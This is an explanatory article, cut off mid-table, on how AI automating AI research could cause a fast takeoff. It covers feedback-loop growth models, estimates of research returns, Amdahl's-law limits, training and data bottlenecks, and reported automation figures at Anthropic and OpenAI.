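# How AI could speed up its own development: four mechanisms of a near-term fast takeoff

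## What a near-term fast takeoff is, and four ways it could start

A fast takeoff is a period in which AI progress that would have taken years at the earlier pace happens within months. The usual reason for expecting one is that AI systems can do part of AI research, so better systems speed up the research that produces still better ones. AI companies already work this way to a large extent. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

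Doubling the pace of AI progress would fall short of this definition, because two years' worth of progress would still take a year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found roughly that pace for the preceding year. At ten times the earlier pace, a year's worth takes about five weeks. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" for nearly the same thing, an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less. Other writers keep that phrase for progress that keeps accelerating by itself, which depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A fast takeoff requires only the pace, so a burst of progress that ran at ten times the normal speed for a year and then died down would still count.

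The underlying argument is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, is a much more quantitative version. His model ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that the second would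 need 10,000 times more effective compute than the first. Crossing that gap takes almost six years if effective compute grows fivefold a year, but two years if it grows a hundredfold a year, which Davidson thought possible once AI was helping with the research.

Assuming fully capable AI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave a 10% chance to a takeoff of under three months, 25% to one of under a year, 50% to under three years and 80% to under ten. He called these numbers unstable. The chance of a takeoff of under a year fell to 10% when he measured from the point where AI could do 20% of AI research to the point where it could do all of it, and rose to 40% when he assumed that the final system would need far less compute to train. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, because when Davidson wrote, he doubted that AI could readily automate even 1% of economic tasks.

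### Speed, suddenness and economic impact

A fast takeoff can be continuous, though people often take the term to mean a sudden jump from a mediocre system one week to a superhuman one the next. Davidson put about 15% on a takeoff of under a year even if progress stayed continuous throughout. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, he gave the example of training algorithms, which had been getting about 2.5 times more efficient each year. Ten years of that progress in a single year would make them about 10,000 times more efficient, which he compared to going from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, almost to GPT-4, its 2023 model. All the intermediate systems would still appear in order, but anyone trying to test them or prepare for them would have weeks for each instead of a year.

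AI's capabilities may also grow faster than its effect on the economy. Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100%, but that actual use, if the AI was safe to deploy, would take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to more than 95%. New technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth, workers and firms resist being replaced, and people hesitate to hand over important decisions. Modest economic growth is therefore weak evidence that no takeoff is under way. Davidson expected use to follow capability closely in AI research itself, because regulation is lighter there and a company that builds a better model has a strong incentive to use it to develop the next one. The company can also do this before anyone outside has seen the model.

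The third distinction is between software progress, which means better algorithms, data, code and training methods, and hardware progress, which means more or better chips. AI could speed up both, but Chan and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a modelling study from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that AI able to do all of AI development could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months on a fixed stock of chips. Software is therefore the more likely starting point for a takeoff in the next few years. Chips still matter a great deal, because researchers need them to test ideas.

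Forethought's study starts from AI that can do the whole job, and Good's argument starts from a machine that already outclasses everyone. A proximate takeoff starts from present systems and their near successors, so the question is whether uneven, partial help is enough to start one. Today's help comes largely from agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer with little human assistance. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

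A fast takeoff is hard to start with AI that does only part of the work, because the rest still takes time. If AI does a fifth of the work instantly, the other four fifths still take 80% of the original time, so the whole goes 1.25 times faster. Davidson estimated similar speed-ups, of about 1.3 times when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research and about 1.8 times at 40%. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over 90% of the work. Present systems could reach that speed-up before then only if they also made the remaining work faster or made some of it unnecessary, as some of the channels described below do.

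### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It contains a neural network, a huge collection of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training means adjusting those numbers until the outputs are good. Much of AI research is a search for better ways to do that.

The process starts with an idea, say a change to the network's structure or a new mixture of training data. Someone writes the code for it and an evaluation, a test of whether the idea helped. Researchers then train one small model with the change and another without it, and compare them. Ideas that pass go on to bigger trials, because results at small scale can mislead. For example, Chan and colleagues note that the advantage of the transformer, the network design behind current language models, is large when training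 compute is high and relatively small when it is low. A lab that judged it only on tiny models would have underrated it.

The company combines the winning ideas in a large training run, in which the network learns from an enormous body of text, mostly by predicting what comes next. The run can take three months or more, and staff watch it throughout for crashes and faults. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools, often by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. The company then deploys the model to customers and to its own researchers, who use it in the next round.

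This account is simplified. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a catalogue of research tasks from an organisation that studies AI trends, describes training as far more complicated than one big run followed by some finishing work. Months-long training runs are still a real delay, but some improvements don't have to wait for a new one. In his 2023 talk, Davidson said that fine-tuning, a light form of further training, often uses less than 1% of the original training compute, and that better prompts or better software around a model may need no retraining at all. A single improvement of this kind could often raise performance in a particular domain by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

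AI development depends on four inputs: researchers, experiment compute (computing power for testing ideas), training compute (computing power for the final model) and data. Experiments and the final training run compete for the same chips. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that a computer can confirm are correct. It is not yet known how well this works in subjects where answers can't be checked so quickly.

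Researchers compare algorithmic improvements with additional chips by using the compute multiplier, the factor of extra compute that would give the same gain as the improvement. If a new method achieves with 100 units of compute what used to take 150, its compute multiplier is 1.5. A second improvement of the same size, if it does not interfere with the first, brings the total to 2.25. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes effective compute as the product of these multipliers and training compute. In Davidson's figures from 2023, training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 2.5-fold, so effective compute was growing about tenfold. If AI had then doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, effective compute would have grown 25-fold a year, which is only 40% faster on the logarithmic scale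 that researchers use for such growth. To double the pace of overall progress with training compute still growing fourfold a year, algorithmic progress would have had to run about three and a half times as fast.

The measure has weaknesses. The transformer has no single compute multiplier, because the multiplier depends on the size of the model. Some improvements also let a model do things its predecessors could not do at all, and these gains are hard to express as a reduction in compute. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to weigh them against gains in efficiency.

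### The four channels

A channel is one distinct way in which more capable AI speeds up the making of better AI.

The most familiar way is for AI to do existing work faster. A routine software upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company says it would normally take two to three days of work. The jobs ran again sooner, but nobody learned anything new about AI. Anthropic chose to publish this example, so it isn't a measure of the typical gain.

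AI can also let researchers run more experiments at once. An agent can set up a test, monitor it and analyse the results while the researcher thinks about something else, so one person can keep several tests going. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest in figures going back to January 2025. OpenAI says its available compute had also grown significantly. More chips would have raised the count even without agents, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the increase came from AI.

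Some steps hold up a project because few people can do them well. When AI can do them too, researchers no longer have to wait for a specialist, and specialists have more time for other work. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where colleagues could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions to focus on improving other systems. OpenAI presents this as anecdotal evidence, but posts asking for technical help in one of its main internal channels also fell.

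Finally, AI can find better algorithms, so that the same chips and data produce a more capable model or produce it sooner. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. This is a modest kind of algorithmic improvement, since people had set the goal and Claude was rewriting existing code. A new design as important as the transformer would be a much bigger discovery. Anthropic replies that such ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental.

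The channels overlap. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared findings with other agents working in parallel. In 800 cumulative hours, with about $18,000 of compute, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People still chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Within those limits, AI supplied labour, tests and ideas at once, and we cannot tell from the final score how much each contributed.

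Other writers divide the subject by type of work. Epoch AI sorts more than sixty research tasks into six groups (deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating), while Anthropic uses two broad categories, engineering and research. Those divisions are useful for working out which tasks AI can do. For estimating how much faster progress could go, it is more useful to ask which shortage the AI relieves: working hours, tests, expertise or ideas. For example, an agent might repair a slow piece of training code overnight. If the researcher could have done it in two days, the agent saved working hours. If only three people in the company knew how, it supplied expertise. If it used a method that none of them had thought of, it supplied an idea. If the faster code lets the team run twice as many trials on the same chips, the agent also eased the shortage of tests.

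## When faster research feeds on itself

Most ways of speeding up research do not compound. When Claude fixed Anthropic's crashing training jobs, the company saved a few days of work, once. If AI tools halved the time every project takes, progress would be twice as fast for as long as people used them, but no faster in the second year than in the first. A speedup compounds only if each improvement in AI shortens the wait for the next one.

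A fast takeoff requires research to be fast, but not to keep accelerating. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of these feedback loops, Ord (2026) warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. But AI would have to improve a lot to get from the roughly twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic to a tenfold one, and compounding would bring those improvements much sooner.

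Steady progress in software is already exponential, so its growing absolute gains can easily be mistaken for acceleration. If efficiency doubles every six months, it reaches four times its starting level after one year and 16 times after two, but the growth rate stays the same. Growth accelerates if each doubling takes less time than the last, such as six months, then five, then four.

### More researchers, harder ideas

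Forethought explains the feedback loop with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. The easy ideas are now used up, so the next doubling takes six papers, which the two copies write in three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four copies write in four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

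Now suppose the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes four and a half. Two copies write the first three in a month and a half, and four copies write the next four and a half in just over a month. Ideas still get harder to find, but progress speeds up because the number of researchers doubles each time, while the number of papers needed less than doubles.

The standard formula for this comes from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on economic growth:

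growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of useful work done per unit of computing power, and L is research labour. Both start at 1, and the equation omits a constant that only sets the unit of time. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only about 52%, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the pace by about 24% unless more researchers join.

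The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β, which is 1.5 with these values. Efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research effort. While humans do the research, a company with an r of 1.5 has to expand its research staff by 59% with each doubling of efficiency to keep efficiency growing at a steady pace.

Full automation removes the need to hire. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A changes the formula to A^λ × A^(−β), or A^(λ−β). When λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as the software improves. When r equals 1, the growth rate stays constant, and when r is below 1, it falls.

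With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the growth rate is A^0.2. Each doubling of A multiplies that rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.2 months, the third 4.5 and the tenth 1.7. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times more efficient, take just under three years. Because the times keep shrinking by the same fraction, infinitely many doublings would take only about 7.7 times as long as the first, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite in a little under four years.

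Swapping the two values, so that λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, lowers r to about 0.67. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the last, so the second takes 6.9 months, the third 7.9 and the tenth about 21. The same thousandfold improvement takes ten years. Both calculations start at the same speed, and each exponent differs by only 0.2 between them, so modest errors in estimating the exponents can greatly change the forecast.

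### Why growth would stop short of infinity

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects infinite efficiency. Any fixed set of chips can do only so much, so r must eventually drop below 1, and at the physical limit it would be zero. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Forethought sees no good reason to think it lies just above human ability, because humans were simply the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science. The first AI able to take over all AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses in growing up, which suggests a lot of room for improvement. Ord points out that progress could stall long before the physical limit, for example at the limits of neural networks or of the available training data.

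Ord also describes a limit on how fast AI can improve, which he calls the generation time. This is the length of one round, in which a system finds an improvement, the company builds it into a new system, and the new system starts looking for the next one. If every round takes at least a month, a year contains at most 12 of them, and 12 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. The total could still be enormous if, for example, efficiency doubled in one month, quadrupled in the next and grew 16-fold in the month after. But efficiency could become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shrank towards zero length, which Ord thinks is very unlikely.

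Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI took over the work and shortened the rounds, settle at a very high but steady rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and level off as the software neared its limits. The accelerating formula would then describe only the first phase, but it could still be a good guide to a large range of capabilities because so much would happen in that short time.

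### What the evidence says about r

Researchers can estimate r from the years when humans did the research, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Epoch AI published the main attempt, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which looked at language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Ho and Whitfill approximated research effort by the number of papers in each field, using OpenAlex, a public catalogue of scholarly work, and took the rate of software improvement from earlier studies.

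Their central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest, 1.89, was for language models, with a 90% interval (the range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, if the model is right) of 1.07 to 3.21. The computer vision estimate was 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning, the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71, wide enough to fit either rapid fading or strong acceleration.

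Paper counts miss the research behind ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers. Computer vision research heavily inspired these connections, but the count of language-model papers leaves that research out. The data on improvement are also limited. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, not a year-by-year record, so they had to assume that the rate of progress had been constant.

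They therefore tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while language-model training became about three times more efficient each year. If compute makes up two thirds of the research input, as they estimate, r comes out just under 1. That figure leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimate.

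Forethought's estimate uses a broader but looser set of comparisons. Its 2025 analysis cites values of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for planning problems), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. For algorithms in general, it divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives about 4. Forethought then raises its overall estimate to 1 to 4, because most of these figures leave out better post-training methods and new abilities, and lowers it to 0.5 to 2, because researchers had a growing supply of chips while making the historical gains.

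This last adjustment matters most. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if AI labour grows while experiment compute does not, all their estimates should fall by a factor of three, to below 1. Chan and colleagues agree that growing compute probably inflated the historical figures, but they also list reasons why r could be higher than estimated. One is that studies usually treat an improvement in AI's intelligence as if it only added more researchers of the same quality. This undervalues smarter systems if even a huge number of mediocre researchers cannot replace one exceptional researcher. With the number of chips held fixed, the historical evidence makes an r above 1 quite possible, but not clearly more likely than an r below 1.

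### How quickly the pace could rise

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to project what would happen after AI took over all AI research. Averaging the central values across the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency would take about 76% as long as the last. They assume the first doubling would take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. The growth rate would reach ten times its starting value after about eight and a half doublings, or roughly a year and a half.

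This projection counts time from full automation, and it holds only if r stays constant and progress isn't limited by compute, data or anything else. The λ of 1.40 is also hard to believe. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace by 2.6, even though researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and say λ and β can't be determined separately from the data, although they hope their ratio is more reliable.

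The separate values matter because r determines only whether growth accelerates, while the gap between λ and β determines how quickly. In the earlier worked example, r was slightly higher than in this projection (1.5 instead of 1.39), but the gap was smaller (0.2 instead of 0.39). With those exponents and the same 4.5-month start, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 31 months. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, it would take about 23 months. Either would still be a fast takeoff, but companies and governments would have six to 14 more months to respond.

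The starting speed also matters, and full automation could raise it sharply before any compounding. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tests, a model produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about one working day for a person. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would match the daily work of 20 million people, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for errors of a factor of ten in either direction. Frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost about as much to run as present systems. With that many researchers, they would also get in one another's way and run short of experiments. Forethought guesses that the jump in labour might cut the time for software to double from about six months to one or two months.

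Even a loop that fades could then produce a lot of progress. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, each later doubling would take 35% longer than the one before. Software efficiency would still double five times in ten months, a gain of about 30-fold. At the earlier pace of one doubling every six months, this would have taken two and a half years. But Forethought notes that a 30-fold gain in a year is perhaps similar to what AI was already achieving in 2025 from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. If chips stayed fixed, software would therefore improve unusually fast, but AI overall would improve at about its usual pace.

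### When AI can do only part of the research

These projections all start at full automation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models how the loop might start earlier. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research work that a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Simpler models combine the two in a single measure of research labour. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

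Efficiency alone cannot keep the loop going, because the tasks that only people can do eventually limit overall progress. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how much extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another, even unlimited AI labour would raise research capacity to only about six times what the human staff could do alone. To go higher, AI has to learn more of the remaining tasks.

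Greater capability alone can't keep increasing the supply of research labour, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 3,000 more, teaching its AI new tasks can never bring the total above the equivalent of 4,000 researchers. To go beyond that, the company needs more efficient AI that can do more work on the same chips.

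In Tadepalli's model, progress can keep accelerating with no extra chips or staff only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling that the remaining human tasks put on research capacity. Tadepalli calls the first effect the efficiency returns and the second the capability returns. Both must be above 1, and a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other. AI never does quite all of the research in this model, but the loop can still sustain itself if the human share shrinks fast enough.

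Nobody outside the companies has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli measures capability indirectly, using METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If people were doing half of the work, their share would drop to 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. After removing the part of this trend that came from growing compute, he estimates the capability returns at 3.45, well above the threshold.

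The efficiency returns are only 1.07. Tadepalli estimates that software has been getting about 2.5 times more efficient a year on fixed tasks, while the research staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. He recalculated both returns 200,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs from plausible ranges. Both were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws, which is the more robust result. Better measurements of how fast efficiency is improving would also reduce the uncertainty more than better measurements of everything else in the model combined.

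The capability estimate is based on 96 tasks, mostly in software, and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. In real research, an agent may fail at a one-hour task that calls for unusual judgement and succeed at a much longer routine one. The model also leaves out the compute that companies need for experiments and training, and a shortage of compute for either would make the loop harder to sustain. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

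### Training runs that last months

The formulas also assume that a company can use an improvement as soon as someone finds it. In practice, many improvements have to wait for the next training run, which takes months. If each generation of AI can design a successor only somewhat better than itself, most of the time between generations might eventually be spent waiting on training.

Companies could respond by making training more efficient and using some of the gain to shorten training runs. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note, starts from an estimate that software must double about five times for the pace of software progress to double. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the company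 uses to halve the length of its training runs. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer but does not stop. Shortening runs this way works only if a company can split the training across enough chips to finish sooner.

The 20% figure also assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. The delay is much longer if full automation arrives suddenly, while runs still take 100 days. In one of the note's simulations, software efficiency becomes infinite in about five months without retraining and 16 months with it. With retraining runs that start at 30 days, it takes ten months. Companies would have good reason to shorten their runs beforehand, because a model that took three months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished if software efficiency was doubling every month.

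A company can also keep improving one model by fine-tuning it and building better software around it, and running the model more efficiently immediately provides more AI labour. Forethought's simulations leave these improvements out, so they may exaggerate the delay. Ord thinks the fastest of these loops, in which an agent repeatedly rewrites the software around itself, might make some progress, but he expects the gains to run out quickly because the model inside doesn't change. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either cheaper training or repeated improvement of one model can go. Long training runs therefore look more likely to delay a takeoff than to prevent one, but the delay could last most of a year.

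### Limited data

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the loop does not depend on having more data, although past progress relied on rapidly growing datasets. Software progress includes getting the same performance from less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. In its analysis, data quality and whether the data covers the right skills are more serious problems than the amount of data.

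Today companies improve training data by filtering internet text, paying experts to demonstrate their work, and building practice tasks from software that people have written. These methods draw on human skill, so they become less useful once AI is better than the best humans. AI would then have to produce better examples than any that exist. One way is to let a model think about a problem for a long time and then train it to reach the same answer quickly. Another is to rely more on tasks with checkable answers, as companies already do in mathematics and programming. AI research suits this approach because an agent can change training code, run it, and measure whether the model learns faster.

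A lack of training data becomes a problem when AI invents something new. Present models understand the transformer well partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If AI invented a replacement, no such material would exist for it, and current models need far more examples than people do to learn a new idea. AI might therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on methods it had invented. It could write its own tutorials and practice problems, but this would take time and compute, and models often learn less well from purely AI-generated data than from a mixture that includes human work.

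Forethought expects these problems to slow the loop but not to stop it accelerating, because they would make each step harder by about the same amount. In the earlier example, each doubling took 13% less time than the one before. That would still be true if data problems made every doubling take 50% longer, but the endless series of doublings would take 11.6 times as long as the original first doubling, instead of 7.7 times. This depends on the slowdown staying roughly constant. If good data became harder to produce with each generation, the difficulty of finding new ideas would in effect rise faster, which means a higher β and a lower r, and the loop could fade.

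Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion, but it is less confident about their effect before one begins. There is plenty of data on writing code but much less on how good researchers decide which experiments to run. If training on some research tasks does little to improve AI's performance on others, companies may have to record or build examples for most parts of the job, which could significantly delay AI that can do all of it.

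## Faster research work: AI takes over coding and routine tasks

AI can speed up research without being able to do a researcher's whole job. When it writes code, finds bugs, monitors training runs and analyses results, people can carry out the same research agenda in fewer hours.

A hypothetical project to test a new mixture of training data might take one researcher 100 hours. She spends 30 hours writing code, 20 debugging it, 10 monitoring the training runs, 20 analysing the results, and 20 deciding what to test and what the results mean. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, those 30 hours become three and the project takes 73. If debugging speeds up by the same factor, the project takes 55 hours, and if monitoring and analysis do too, it takes 28. The decisions still take 20 hours, so their share of the project rises from 20% to 71%.

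Some tasks can delay a project for much longer than they take to do. If a training run crashes at two in the morning, restarting it might take a person five minutes, but nobody is there until nine. An agent that restarts it immediately saves five minutes of work and seven hours of waiting. Debugging is similar, because one obscure fault can hold up a project for days.

Researchers have been handing over more of these tasks to AI agents. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January 2026. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning still made up very little of the total.

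### Amdahl's law

The imaginary project follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. The parts of a job that do not get faster limit how much faster the whole job can go:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI speeds up half the work tenfold, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If it speeds up 80% of the work tenfold, the overall speed-up is about 3.6.

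Beyond that point, speeding up the routine work further would not help much, and even modest help with the researcher's decisions would be worth more. If AI did 80% of her work instantly, she would still need 20 hours for her decisions, so the project would go five times as fast. If the routine work stayed at ten times its old speed but AI helped her decide twice as fast, the project would take 18 hours, making it about 5.6 times as fast.

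In its 2025 forecast, AI 2027, the AI Futures Project estimated how long people would need to reach each milestone without AI help or extra chips, then divided that time by a speed-up for the AI available at each stage. The speed-up is 5 times for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 for a system much better than the best people at everything. By this estimate, people would need about 19 years to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one. At 25 times the speed, that would take about nine months.

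The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that speed-ups this large require AI to accelerate almost every part of AI development. That work includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of these tasks will be harder to automate than others. Suppose there are 200 tasks and AI is better than people at 190 of them. If the other ten make up 1% of the work, progress can't be more than 100 times faster, however good AI is at the rest.

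AI 2027 had already replied to a version of this objection. It supposes that running experiments takes half of researchers' time and that AI doesn't speed this up at all. Progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments, because researchers would need fewer of them. The essay responds that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire long after it can run them.

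Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a more damaging reply. The forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that does the whole job of the best human researcher, so no important task is left for people. Even where the AI is no better than a person, it works about 30 times faster. Greenblatt thinks compute is the serious limit at that stage. The essay's author accepted that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. How long it will take to build AI with no important weaknesses is still disputed.

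Amdahl's law therefore has little bearing on the later stages of AI 2027, but it does apply to present systems, which still leave a lot of work to people. The limit can loosen as AI learns more tasks and the human share shrinks. It can also loosen if researchers change how they work and have AI do a lot of extra work to save some of their own time. For example, a researcher who used to spend a day deciding which of five fixes to try can now have agents try all five.

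### How much of the work AI does now

The essay proposed a test of the objection. If AI gave a lot of help but only with a fixed set of tasks, the bottlenecks were real, but if it gave at least modest help with more and more tasks, they probably were not limiting progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since provided relevant data in an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does.

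To build the index, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records for July 2026 into 378 detailed categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. One Claude model investigated how people did each kind of task, and another rated how far AI had automated it, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

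The help is therefore broad, though Claude is partly grading its own contribution. The 26% also doesn't mean that the company needs 26% fewer human hours, because someone still has to supervise the tasks that AI leads, and the index doesn't measure how long that takes.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. By October the average was 5.7, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over the same period, the median researcher's daily use, valued at the prices customers pay, rose from more than $600 to $2,400, which would come to about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI evidently finds the agents useful, but running time is a poor measure of how useful, because eight hours spent on a hopeless approach count the same as eight hours spent solving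 the problem.

In October, OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed the mix of tasks they gave the agents, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what to delegate. Success rates also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

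A 46% success rate saves less than 46% of the time, because someone has to explain each task and check the result. Suppose this takes 15 minutes for a three-hour task, and the researcher has to do the whole task herself whenever the agent fails. At a 23% success rate, the average task takes her about 2.6 hours, a speed-up of 1.2 times. At 46% it takes about 1.9 hours (1.6 times), and at 90% it would take 33 minutes (about 5.5 times). Real failures often waste less time than this, since half-finished work can be useful. But the biggest gains come when an agent goes from succeeding often to succeeding nearly always.

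### Does more code mean more research?

Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and has greatly increased the total. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies about researcher uplift, the factor by which human researchers would have to speed up to match the help they get from AI. An uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as making every researcher do everything twice as fast.

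He assumed that researchers spent half their time on coding before AI, and that AI had not sped up anything else. Under a strict version of Amdahl's law, where every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, even infinitely fast coding could only double research output and the amount of code written. Anthropic's researchers produced eight times as much code, so they must have been using more of it for each piece of research. If they were spending their time sensibly, the extra code must have had some value.

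To estimate how much, Kwa used a standard formula from economics:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

The exponent β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Nobody knows how easily code can replace other work, but this formula assumes a particular answer. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula with an extra number, σ (sigma), for how easy that replacement is. When σ is low, researchers need both code and other work, as people need left and right shoes. When it is high, more of one can largely make up for less of the other.

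| σ | How much faster coding must be, per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
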